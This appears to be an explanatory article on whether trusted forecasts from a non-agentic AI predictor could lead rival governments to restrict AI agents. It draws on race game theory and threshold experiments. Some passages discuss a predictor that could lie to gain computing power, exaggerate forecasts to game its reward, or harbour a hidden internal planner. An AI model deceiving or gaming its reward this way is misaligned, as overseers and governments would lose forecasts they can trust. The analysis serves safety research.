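# Can trustworthy AI forecasts of AI risk persuade governments to restrict AI agents?

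## The objection that a safe predictor cannot stop other developers, and the forecasting reply

A non-agentic predictor is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that gives probabilities for statements and is not trained to bring about any outcome. Some researchers want to build very capable predictors of this kind as a safer alternative to AI agents, which choose actions to bring about goals. Critics object that one safe predictor does not stop other developers from building dangerous agents. The forecasting reply is that a trusted predictor's forecasts of the danger would lead states to restrict agents by setting binding limits on building or deploying them above some level of capability, so no developer would need to stop its rivals by force.

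### Agents, predictors and pivotal acts

In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain what he called a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can follow or ignore. The essayist Gwern quotes Karnofsky's definition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool calculates which action would score highest on some measure and summarises the calculation for a person. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action, as a self-driving car does.

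A predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Unlike a tool, it does not search for the best action. Much of the debate uses an older word, "oracle", for an AI that only answers questions. The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, which the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio is pursuing at the nonprofit LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes. Its safety argument concerns hidden goals inside the predictor. The argument does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, and it would not stop anyone from making the predictor part of an agent. Even if the argument succeeds completely, it shows only that one system is safe.

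Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defines a pivotal act in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) as a single large act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. The phrase usually refers to one AI developer using its own AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who uses the example most, says that he does not advocate it and offers it only as a slight overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take.

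### The objection

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the objection in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). People often ask him why developers could not limit AI to some safe use. He answers that "a sponge is very passively safe" too, but building one does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

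Yudkowsky argues that chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the problem, because weaker actors would gain the same capability later unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. He concludes that the leading developer must use its AI to do something large enough to stop the others. An AI that can do that is too powerful for its limits alone to make it safe. He thinks no modest act would suffice, because if one would, people could do it today without AI.

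Yudkowsky also considered something close to the forecasting reply, which was that GPT-4, then OpenAI's next language model, might improve public reasoning by posting scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. He wrote that this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook, or an open-source group a year later. The forecasting reply is aimed at states, which can compel developers, rather than at Twitter users, who cannot. It also relies on a record of forecasts that people can score, rather than on good arguments. But his test still applies. Hundreds of scientists have already signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so a predictor has to contribute something that their warning lacked. The only plausible candidate is credibility that no human expert has, including with governments that distrust the experts' country.

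Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools. A human who approves each action slows the system down. If the human accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading operation, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole more than twice as fast, so a firm that removes the human will outcompete one that keeps the human. Gwern thinks agents will also be better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more than one that can't. An agent can also match any tool, since it can always decline to act. He concludes that a world which relies on tools is a highly unstable equilibrium. More recently, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, makes a similar argument that the laboratories are making their AIs agentic because users want it and it makes business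 sense.

If Gwern is right about intelligence, the best forecaster might itself be an agent, which would be a problem for the forecasting reply. Bengio expects the opposite. In a 2026 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he predicted that a system trained to find causal explanations would cope better with unfamiliar situations than current models do. Nobody had yet trained a full-scale Scientist AI, so the question was open. Gwern's economic argument looks stronger, but he grants that legal regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and the forecasting reply depends on their doing so. He also says the pressure to adopt agents will always be there.

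### Where the reply comes from

No published work appears to set out the whole reply, so any full version has to be pieced together from partial statements. The shortest, from online forums where AI safety researchers argue, is a suggestion to build an oracle and ask it how to avoid the risk from other people's agents. It doesn't explain what the oracle would answer or why anyone else would follow its advice.

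Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, comes closer in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his response to *AGI Ruin*. He calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided and argues that aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in several ways at once, including by "convincingly demonstrating the risk posed by unaligned AI", so no particular act has to be decisive. Christiano did not have a pure predictor in mind or claim that a demonstration would be enough. He also wrote there that even a consensus about the risk might well meet a totally unproductive response, and that COVID-19 had lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to such a challenge. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives AI forecasts of danger a narrower role. In a project where AIs do the AI research, forecasting AIs would estimate the chance that the project's safeguards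 will fail in the next round of breakthroughs, as one of several layers of monitoring.

In a 2019 post, *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, Steven Byrnes used Gwern's argument to defend oracles. He argued that however safe an AI people learn to build, someone will always be able to gain by building a more powerful and less safe one. Society will therefore have to solve the coordination problem at some point, and Byrnes thought it might as well do so once it has oracles, which already deliver much of the benefit. He gave two reasons why stopping at oracles would be easier than stopping at restrained agents. First, a rogue employee could make a restrained agent unrestrained with a small change, whereas an oracle would probably need more work. Second, a rule that an AGI may do nothing except put pixels on a screen is simple enough that outside auditors might be able to verify it, and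 no rule about "sufficiently cautious" agents would be that simple.

Byrnes argues that a restriction could hold, but he doesn't explain how governments would come to want one, and he assumes that someone has already solved the technical problem of building a safe oracle. In 2022 he added a note that the post has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking. Commenters had pointed out early on that a company or government that has gained from each upgrade of its systems will insist that the next upgrade is still on the permitted side of the line. The line is also commercially awkward, since Byrnes said that a voice assistant that can phone a hospital on request would count as an agent.

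The forecasting reply uses Bengio's predictor, but it should not be attributed to him. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he bases his hopes for policy mostly on things other than forecasts. He would use the predictor to block harmful actions by existing agents, and later to build safe agents. He argues that governments will find it easier to demand proof of safety if safe systems can compete. He also wants a coalition of countries to develop AI under a treaty with verification.

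Critch calls a large change for the better a pivotal outcome. A single institution could bring it about alone, which he calls a pivotal act, or several states and companies could each do a part, which he calls a pivotal process. He thinks the process is safer and more practical, because a laboratory that intends to destroy everyone's chips frightens other laboratories into racing against it and has to hire people willing to violate others' property and borders. The forecasting reply proposes a pivotal process. It aims at the outcome Yudkowsky demands, a world in which nobody builds the dangerous agent, but relies on legislatures, regulators and treaties to bring it about.

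Critch's example was a network of devices that would disable any hardware running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence would be used against countries that refused. These are fair questions, and they also apply to the forecasting reply. A binding restriction needs inspectors, penalties, and ultimately some way of dealing with a state that will not join. The forecasting reply would shift the use of force from a company to governments, which have legal authority to use it and can be held accountable for it.

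### Five links

For the reply to succeed, five things have to be true together.

1. The forecast is accurate. The predictor must be well calibrated, which means that of the events to which it gives 10 percent, about one in ten happens, and it must stay so on a question without precedent. The forecast that officials need is a conditional one: the probability of catastrophe if states adopt a stated restriction, beside its probability if they do not. A bare figure of 20 percent would tell them nothing about what a law could change.

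2. Those who must act can check that the forecast deserves trust. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains the hopeful version of this step. AI systems could outdo the best human forecasters on testable questions, and the trust they earned there could carry over to more controversial questions that are harder to verify. Catastrophe from AI is a question of the second sort, and nobody can score the answer in time to use it.

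3. Officials come to believe it. Bengio said in the interview that he had talked with at least a dozen governments in a year, and that their biggest mistake was to picture future AI as a slightly improved version of today's. In his experience people change their minds after hours of conversation, almost one on one. A number in a briefing paper gets far less time than that.

4. Belief changes what states do. A minister may accept the forecast and still put growth or a military lead first, much as governments have accepted the science of climate change and gone on permitting emissions. Sceptics in the 2022 debate pointed to gain-of-function research, experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The world had not banned it, although its danger is easier to grasp and there is much less money in it.

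5. Enough states act in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its requirements that humanity keep the ability to slow or halt AI development and, ideally, to verify that everyone has complied. That ability may not last. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, identifies the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as developments that could put restraint out of reach, and warns that governments may be unable to tell when they are passing the point of no return.

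### Why a chain of plausible steps can be weak

Suppose that the forecast is accurate with probability 0.8. Given that it is, suppose that the relevant people can check it with probability 0.6, that officials then believe it with probability 0.5, that their belief changes policy with probability 0.4, and that enough states act in time with probability 0.5. These numbers are invented, and none of them looks hopeless. Yet

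0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.048,

or about 5 percent. A perfectly accurate predictor would raise the total only to 6 percent. Doubling the chance that belief changes policy would raise it to almost 10. For the whole chain to hold with probability 0.9, each link would have to hold with probability of about 0.98.

Multiplying the probabilities works because each one is conditional on the earlier links having held. Estimating the links separately and then multiplying can give a badly wrong answer, because the links share causes. Belief, policy and timing, for example, might all depend on whether governments are attentive or absorbed in rivalry. If these two cases are equally likely, and each link holds independently with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, then each link has an overall probability of 0.5. Multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent, but the correct probability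 that all three hold is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5 percent.

Dependence can therefore help the reply a good deal, but it can also hurt it. Spending months checking the predictor leaves less time to legislate, and the evidence may become convincing only once agents are strong and widespread. Worse, a government convinced by the forecast that agents will be powerful may decide to build them before its rivals do.

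Whether 5 percent is a good result depends on the goal. If the goal is to improve the odds, 5 percent may be well worth pursuing, and a restriction that covered only the leading countries for a few years would count as a success. Christiano reasons in this way. He concedes that a policy change on the necessary scale would be historically unusual, but he thinks it is much more likely than human survival is by Yudkowsky's overall estimate, and he expects governments to react strongly to any developer that plans to seize control. To replace a pivotal act, however, a restriction must reach every place where somebody could build a dangerous agent, and it must keep holding as the cost of building one falls. By the standard of *AGI Ruin*, a few years of restraint among the leading countries is only a delay. Bengio describes the same requirement in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety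 seriously*. He writes that if humanity solved the coordination problem perfectly, solving alignment would not be an absolute necessity, because people could simply refrain from risky experiments "anywhere".

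## Why a predictor without goals might be believed, and what its honesty does not cover

Governments already hear warnings about AI from people who may have a motive to distort them. A company may exaggerate the power of its product, and a campaigner may want a ban. A chatbot trained on human approval may tell users what they seem to want to hear. The case for believing a Scientist AI is that its training is designed to prevent such motives. Bengio and colleagues describe this design as a series of requirements on the data, the training target and the training process.

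### How the design answers distrust

Today's language models learn by continuing text that people wrote, so they answer questions as a person might, and the answers may be false or flattering. For Scientist AI, a program would first convert every record into one of two forms. Measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems would go in as facts. Nearly everything else would go in as a communication act, a record that a named source made a statement at a certain time and place. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, Company X states on some date that its product is safe. The record shows only that the company made the statement, and the predictor estimates separately whether the product is safe.

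Users could then ask about the world instead of asking what people would say about it. But in politics and psychology, almost every record is something a person said or wrote, so the predictor might never learn to judge facts there. The design therefore requires the predictor, whenever it tries to explain why someone made a claim, to include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations and give it a probability. Bengio and colleagues assume that what the predictor learns from mathematics and measurement will carry over to politics, but they say builders must test this, for example by asking the same question in paraphrase and in translation.

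The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability a statement should have after one starts from some initial probabilities (the prior) and updates them on all the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the product has a 50 percent chance of being safe before Company X speaks. Companies with safe products announce the fact 95 percent of the time, and companies with unsafe products make the same announcement 80 percent of the time. The posterior probability that the product is safe is

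(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

The announcement adds only four points, because the company would probably have made it anyway. Scientist AI would do the same with causal models of the whole world, starting from a prior that favours models with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate the resulting posterior exactly, so a neural network approximates it, and the training objective reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior. This addresses the fear of flattery, because for a given prior and dataset the right answer to a question is a single number, whatever the minister asking hopes to hear.

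A hidden motive is harder to rule out. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said the problem with earlier plans for oracles was that they would have rewarded a system for predicting the future well. Such a system could gain by lying now to get more computing power later, or by making the world easier to predict, and a world without people is very easy to predict. Scientist AI would learn only to explain a fixed set of past data. Its developers must not reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers bring about. This rules out even choosing between two saved versions based on which made fewer errors after release. Events after release can be used only as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run. Bengio and colleagues call such training consequence-invariant.

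Training has a random element, so it could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the posterior overall, and prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most C × R. Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could raise that fraction.

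The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that C and R are small. R should be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. For example, a predictor acting as a chatbot's safety filter might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users, always in the same direction, to let the chatbot slowly damage their mental health. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error of this kind, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, since real errors are not independent. C should be small because nothing in the training signal favours the dangerous predictors. Nobody can compute either quantity in practice. A search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but it could not establish the claim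 even if it found none.

This argument applies only partly to forecasting for governments. To deceive a suspicious official who asks hundreds of related questions, a predictor would have to keep its false answers consistent, and the bound covers that kind of coordination. But a cabinet might rely on a single number. Answering 5 percent when the posterior is 15 percent requires no coordination, and it could be enough to defeat a bill.

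The official can at least ask for reasons. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on the question, the predictor gives each a probability, and the system averages over several such sets. For a question about catastrophe, the statements might include that agents will be able to copy themselves to outside servers, or that developers would notice in time. Anyone who doubts the forecast can ask about each statement separately. Training penalises explanations that sound good but don't support their conclusions, because they are inconsistent with the probabilities of their parts. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might still encode beliefs that it cannot express in words. The design solves only part of this general problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

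### Honest and wrong

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic. An honest predictor reports the posterior, which can be mistaken. If the dataset holds too little information about some hazard, the predictor will honestly underrate it. The safety argument does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or the possibility that someone engineers the prior or the choice of data so that the honest answer serves a purpose. The accuracy claims apply as data and computing power grow without limit, so they give little indication of how good any particular system's forecasts would be.

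The predictor learns causal mechanisms from the past, so the mechanisms that govern the future must already have been at work then. This requirement is especially awkward for forecasts of AI catastrophe. It is reasonable for physics, and may be for how companies behave under competition or how agents pursue goals. But the dataset contains no such catastrophe, and the mechanisms might combine in ways that are hard to predict from the past. Bengio expects a predictor that lacks information to give a probability far from 0 and 1, with a wide interval around it. That would be the right answer, but a minister who prefers not to act could easily use it as an excuse.

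### What LawZero has built so far

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It lists requirements for the program that separates claims from facts, but doesn't supply the program. LawZero started in June 2025 and announced in September 2026 that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 Canadian magazine article. The predictor will start as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by existing agents.

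Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion adjustable weights, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It would also continue training a large existing model with the new objective. The second approach is much cheaper and gives a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantee holds only for training from scratch. Early on, most of the open models that LawZero tried did worse on standard tests after a little further training on any data, probably because their makers had fitted them to the tests. This makes it hard to show that the new training preserves ability. Bengio thinks a proof of concept will cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a full-scale model billions. So the predictor in the forecasting reply is still a design, with no record of forecasts that a government could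 examine.

### Whether a predictor stays a predictor

Critics of oracles have long doubted that prediction and agency can be fully separated. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, described how a short program could turn a predictor into an agent. The program would ask the predictor how likely each available action is to achieve some goal, carry out the action most likely to achieve it, and repeat.

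Bengio accepts the point and relies on it for the safe agents he hopes to build later, which would ask the predictor about a user's goal and a safety goal together. He argues that the goals sit in the scaffold, ordinary code around the predictor that people can read and audit, while the predictor itself still has no stake in the outcome. In its overview, LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness and what it is able to do. The design limits the last two while raising the first.

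This is a fair defence of the forecast's honesty, because a forecast is no less honest if someone else could misuse the forecaster. It helps a government less if that government wants to ban agents and permit predictors. Byrnes expected that turning an oracle into an agent would take extra work. That work might be small for a predictor that has learned about actions and their consequences. It might also be considerable, since Wiblin pointed out that very knowledgeable models of a year or two earlier could hardly navigate a web page until companies trained them to act.

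Critics also worry that something like a planner might form inside the network, because a predictor has to model planning and deception to forecast what agents will do. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner could do damage only by appearing in the explanations, where people could find it, or by sustaining the kind of coordinated error that they argue is very rare. They add that this reply would not hold if developers trained the predictor on feedback from its own actions in the world, as they train today's agents. That training would bring back the pressure that the design removes, and competition gives developers a reason to try it.

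### Forecasts that change what they forecast

If the predictor existed and governments listened to it, its forecast would affect the thing it forecasts. This is called performative prediction, and a simple case shows the problem. Suppose catastrophe is 30 percent likely if states do not restrict agents and 3 percent likely if they do. Suppose also that announcing a probability p of catastrophe leads to restriction with probability 2p, so that restriction is certain once p reaches 50 percent.

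| Announced probability of catastrophe | Chance of restriction | Resulting probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 20% | 24.6% |
| 19.5% | 39% | 19.5% |
| 30% | 60% | 13.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 3% |

An announcement of 30 percent makes itself too high, and one of 10 percent makes itself too low. The announcement that remains correct after people react to it has to satisfy

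p = 0.30 × (1 − 2p) + 0.03 × 2p = 0.30 − 0.54p,

so p = 0.30 / 1.54, or about 19.5 percent. This number is accurate, but it is a poor guide to policy. It mixes the danger of agents with a guess about what governments will do, so a minister who reads it is partly reading a forecast of the minister's own behaviour.

The example also shows why the ban on rewarding consequences matters. Suppose developers rewarded the predictor for keeping the squared gap between its announced probability and the eventual outcome small. It would do best by announcing about 27 percent, although the true probability would then be about 15 percent. Exaggerating makes restriction more likely, and restriction makes the outcome easier to predict. Up to a point, this reduces the expected squared gap more than the exaggeration increases it. A system with the goal of preventing the catastrophe would announce 50 percent.

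Bengio and colleagues handle the problem by treating the release of a forecast as an action whose effects the predictor can estimate. The scaffold has the predictor estimate how likely the event is if the system publishes the number q, and searches for a q that equals the resulting estimate. Here it would find 19.5 percent. Sometimes several numbers qualify, as in Bengio's example of an election in which voters trust the AI so much that whichever candidate it names will win. The scaffold then has to choose by explicit rules that outsiders can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

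Sometimes no number matches the probability that results from announcing it, and the scaffold can then pick the one with the smallest mismatch. Suppose governments restrict agents exactly when the announced probability of catastrophe reaches 20 percent. Announcing 19.9 leaves the true probability at 30, a mismatch of about 10 points. Announcing 20 lowers it to 3, a mismatch of 17. The scaffold would therefore announce 19.9, which makes a catastrophe ten times more likely than announcing 20 would. An auditor who had approved the rule in general might not notice this effect.

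A conditional forecast avoids most of this problem. The predictor publishes two probabilities, 30 percent without restriction and 3 percent with it, and neither depends on how likely governments are to act. This holds in the example because publication affects the danger only through restriction. If the announcement also made developers rush to finish before a law arrived, the 30 percent figure would rise. The forecast must also describe what restriction would cause. If states restricted agents only after alarming incidents, restriction would tend to accompany danger, and a predictor that reported only that correlation could make a good law look harmful. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to distinguish between observing an event and bringing it about, at least for its own published forecasts, and a policy forecast needs the same distinction.

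Conditional forecasts have a political weakness, because people will only ever see one of the two futures. Suppose states believe a forecast that the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent without a restriction and 3 percent with one, and so they restrict agents. There is then a 97 percent chance that no catastrophe follows, in which case opponents will point out that the predictor warned of 30 percent and nothing happened. This would not be evidence against the predictor, because someone who put the risk at 3 percent with or without a restriction would have given the same 97 percent chance of no catastrophe. But it gives no reason to renew the restriction either, and the companies that lose money because of it will keep asking for its repeal. The 30 percent warning can be tested only if states ignore it, and even then a correct warning would look false 70 percent of the time.

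### Who could check the predictor

Canada and Germany are funding the most advanced project of this kind. A government in Beijing or Washington might accept everything above about the design and still suspect that the actual system favours its sponsors. It could start by questioning the system from outside, in its own language, to look for contradictions and score answers to questions whose outcomes are now known. This would expose a carelessly built system, but it would not show that the makers had followed the training rules, since Bengio and colleagues admit that consequence-invariance is hard to test or certify from a predictor's answers alone. A dishonest maker could also alter a single important answer among thousands of unaltered ones.

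Auditors would therefore need to see the training objective, the rule for choosing between versions, and the scaffold. The scaffold can withhold an answer when publishing it would make a designated harm more likely, and its owners decide what counts as harm and how much risk is too much. Without seeing those settings, a foreign government could not tell what a missing answer meant. Auditors would also need to know that the model they examined was the one that produced the forecast. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that treaties between states that distrust each other as much as the United States and China do will need technical means of verification, perhaps in the software or the chips, and that too few researchers are working on them.

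Open training data would settle other suspicions. Bengio says that engineers would decide which sources count as fact by database, not by individual statement. A rival state could check whether a ministry's economic statistics had gone in as measurements or as the ministry's claims, and could look for planted material. Storing false documents as claims reduces their influence, but Bengio and colleagues do not rule out attacks that distort the whole dataset or the program that sorts it. Full openness may be impossible, because some of the best evidence about dangerous agents belongs to companies. Lu and Bengio propose that countries collect such evidence in common formats and let trusted organisations combine it while protecting confidentiality. Rival states would first have to find an organisation they both trust.

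The strongest check would be for the rival to train its own predictor. A given prior, dataset and class of models determine a single posterior, so two teams that use the same ones should get nearly the same answers. A large gap would suggest tampering or too little computing power. The rival could then repeat the work with data of its own choosing, including secret data. If the forecast of catastrophe stayed high, the rival would have a reason to believe it that didn't depend on trusting anyone abroad. If it fell, the two sides could compare the statements behind each forecast to find where they disagree.

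The two predictors could agree and still both be wrong, because systems trained largely on the same internet and scientific literature could share many errors. Replicating the predictor at full scale would also cost billions of dollars and take time that governments might not have. Giving the rival a copy would be quicker and cheaper, but it would also give the rival the main component of a capable agent.

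## What a shared forecast changes between rival states: models and laboratory games

Even if two rival governments believe the same forecast, whether they restrict AI agents depends on what each could gain by building them and what each expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, helps work out when belief in the danger would be enough to make both governments restrict agents.

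### A race between two states

Each state either restrains itself, by not building dangerous agents, or races to build them. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets −5. If both race, each gets 2, because both spend money on the race and neither gains a lead. But if either state races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, in which case both get −100 instead. These numbers are invented. A state's expected payoffs are then as follows:

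| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | −5 − 95p |
| State races | 10 − 110p | 2 − 102p |

If p is 2 percent, a state with a restrained rival gets 7.8 by racing and 4 by restraint. With a racing rival, it gets about 0 by racing and −6.9 by restraint. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get about 0, although both would get 4 if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which promises of restraint are worth little because each state gains by breaking its promise.

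A shared forecast of 20 percent would make mutual restraint possible but would not guarantee it. A state gains by racing against a restrained rival only if 10 − 110p is greater than 4, which means p must be below 6/110, or about 5.5 percent. At 20 percent, a lone racer expects −12, so if both states are restraining themselves, neither has a reason to start racing. But if both are racing, neither has a reason to stop, because each expects −18.4 if it continues and −24 if it restrains itself alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, one much better than the other, and each state does best by matching the other.

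*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, derives the same two games from a more general model. A state that races against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the payoff for building AGI first, B is the payoff for coming second, and x is the cautious state's chance of winning. If coming first is worth 10 more than coming second and x is 0.2, racing gains a state 3, so mutual caution is stable if the shared loss from racing is more than 3.

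They also consider states that invest year after year without knowing when AGI will arrive. Profits earned before then also matter, most of all while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given year. A state that earns more by accelerating may do so even if it fully accepts the forecast.

The dividing line also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the line at 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter replied that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might accept a much higher risk.

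Leaders may also care less about a catastrophe because it is further off. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a future one. Its formula for a state's security includes only the two sides' capabilities, so no forecast of catastrophe could change the result. That conclusion seems too strong, but timing does matter. In the two-state game, a leader who treated a catastrophe as half as bad as it really is would keep racing until p reached 10 percent.

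### Why a race can continue despite the forecast

When the rival is racing, the catastrophe is equally likely whether or not a state races too. The loss of 100 therefore cancels out of the comparison, and racing is better by 7(1 − p), which is positive for any p below 1.

This cancellation is the main result of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025). In Tan's model the race has already begun, each side expects the other to deploy, and whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Making the catastrophe worse does not slow either side and only enlarges what Tan calls the suicide region, the set of conditions in which states deploy an AI even though they expect it to do more harm than good. Tan concludes that smaller disasters would not stop the race either.

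Tan attributes the difference from the RAND result to timing, because Abraham and colleagues model a choice states make before the race starts. So a forecast that persuades governments before they commit to racing could have much more effect than the same forecast a few years later. In the table above, RAND's result appears where the rival restrains and Tan's where the rival races.

The cancellation also requires that a second racer adds nothing to the risk. Suppose instead that the risk is 20 percent with one racer and 30 percent with two. If its rival races, a state then gets −24 by holding back and −28.6 by racing too, so it should hold back whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, holding back is better once the risk with two racers is above about 25.5 percent. A useful conditional forecast would therefore give the risk with one state racing separately from the risk with two.

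Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find conditions in which a state should pause even if its rival does not. They assume that racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the two states are equally capable and the winner takes the whole prize, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state should pause whatever the other does. But a "pause" in this model means developing with maximum safety, and a state that pauses can still win the race. Because a state that stopped development could not win, the model probably overstates the appeal of pausing alone.

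### Trust and verification

In the coordination game, a state's choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to restrain itself. Call this probability r. Restraint is the better choice when

r × (110p − 6) > (1 − r) × 7(1 − p).

The left side is the loss a state avoids by restraining if its rival also restrains, and the right side is the loss it suffers by restraining if its rival races. Each loss is weighted by the probability that the rival acts that way.

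| Shared forecast of catastrophe (p) | Confidence needed that the rival will restrain (r) |
|---|---|
| 6% | 92% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 7% |

A more alarming forecast therefore reduces the trust that states need, but it gives them no information about what the rival is doing in its data centres. A government that suspects a secret programme could put r below 26 percent and race, even though both sides believe the forecast of 20 percent. Inspections would help prevent this. The LessWrong post argues that a treaty would not strictly need enforcement once each side was sure of the other's compliance. This is right only while both sides believe the forecast. A new government that put the risk at 2 percent would have a reason to cheat, and inspectors would give the other state some warning.

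Each state also needs to know what the other believes. Two governments might both privately accept a forecast of 20 percent while each thinks the other believes 2 percent. Each would expect the other to race, and so would race too. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risk, meaning each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A published forecast from a system that both sides have examined could help create common knowledge, which separate secret briefings could not do.

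### When only one government believes

Suppose state A believes the risk is 20 percent and state B believes it is 2 percent. B will race whatever A does. A would prefer mutual restraint, but it expects B to race, so it races too. Both states therefore race, just as they would if neither had believed the forecast.

A now has a strong reason to change B's behaviour, because A estimates that it would gain 22.4 if both sides showed restraint instead of racing. B estimates that it would gain only 3.8 by racing against a restrained A. If A offered trade or technology worth 5 to both sides in return for verified restraint, both would be better off accepting.

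A could also use force. Sabotage or an attack would look worthwhile to A if it stopped B and A's losses from using force were less than 22.4. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that policymakers who dismiss rogue AI as science fiction may underestimate the danger, but their disbelief may also make preventive war less likely. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons. A forecast that convinced only one of them might therefore add a risk of war to the risk from AI.

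This kind of disagreement is quite likely. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter essay, observes that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders understand uncertainty differently even within one government. The disagreement might narrow if the rival could train its own predictor. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both leave differing beliefs to future work, although the forecasting reply depends heavily on such differences.

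### Threshold games in the laboratory

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett develops a similar theory for climate treaties. He explains that if countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies and crossing it would do enough harm, fear of crossing it can take the place of a treaty's penalties.

Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) tested this idea with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pool, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing 1 euro each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to every player. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each player lost 15 euros. An equal share of the 150 was 15 chips, which cost 6 euros. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged a personal amount, neither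 of which was binding.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the disaster. Ten of these 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between 10 and 20 euros, which made no significant difference. Another 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. In 16 of these groups, players gave so little that disaster was certain. The other four faced at least an 80 percent chance of disaster, and it happened in all four.

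The collapse happens because uncertainty about the threshold turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine players have given 135, a player who gives 14 instead of 15 saves 1 euro and loses 15 euros. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by at most 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth at most 15 cents to the player, who also gets 5 cents back for the chip, but the chip costs 1 euro.

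By the same reasoning, cooperation should break down once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with ten groups for each range.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
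| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
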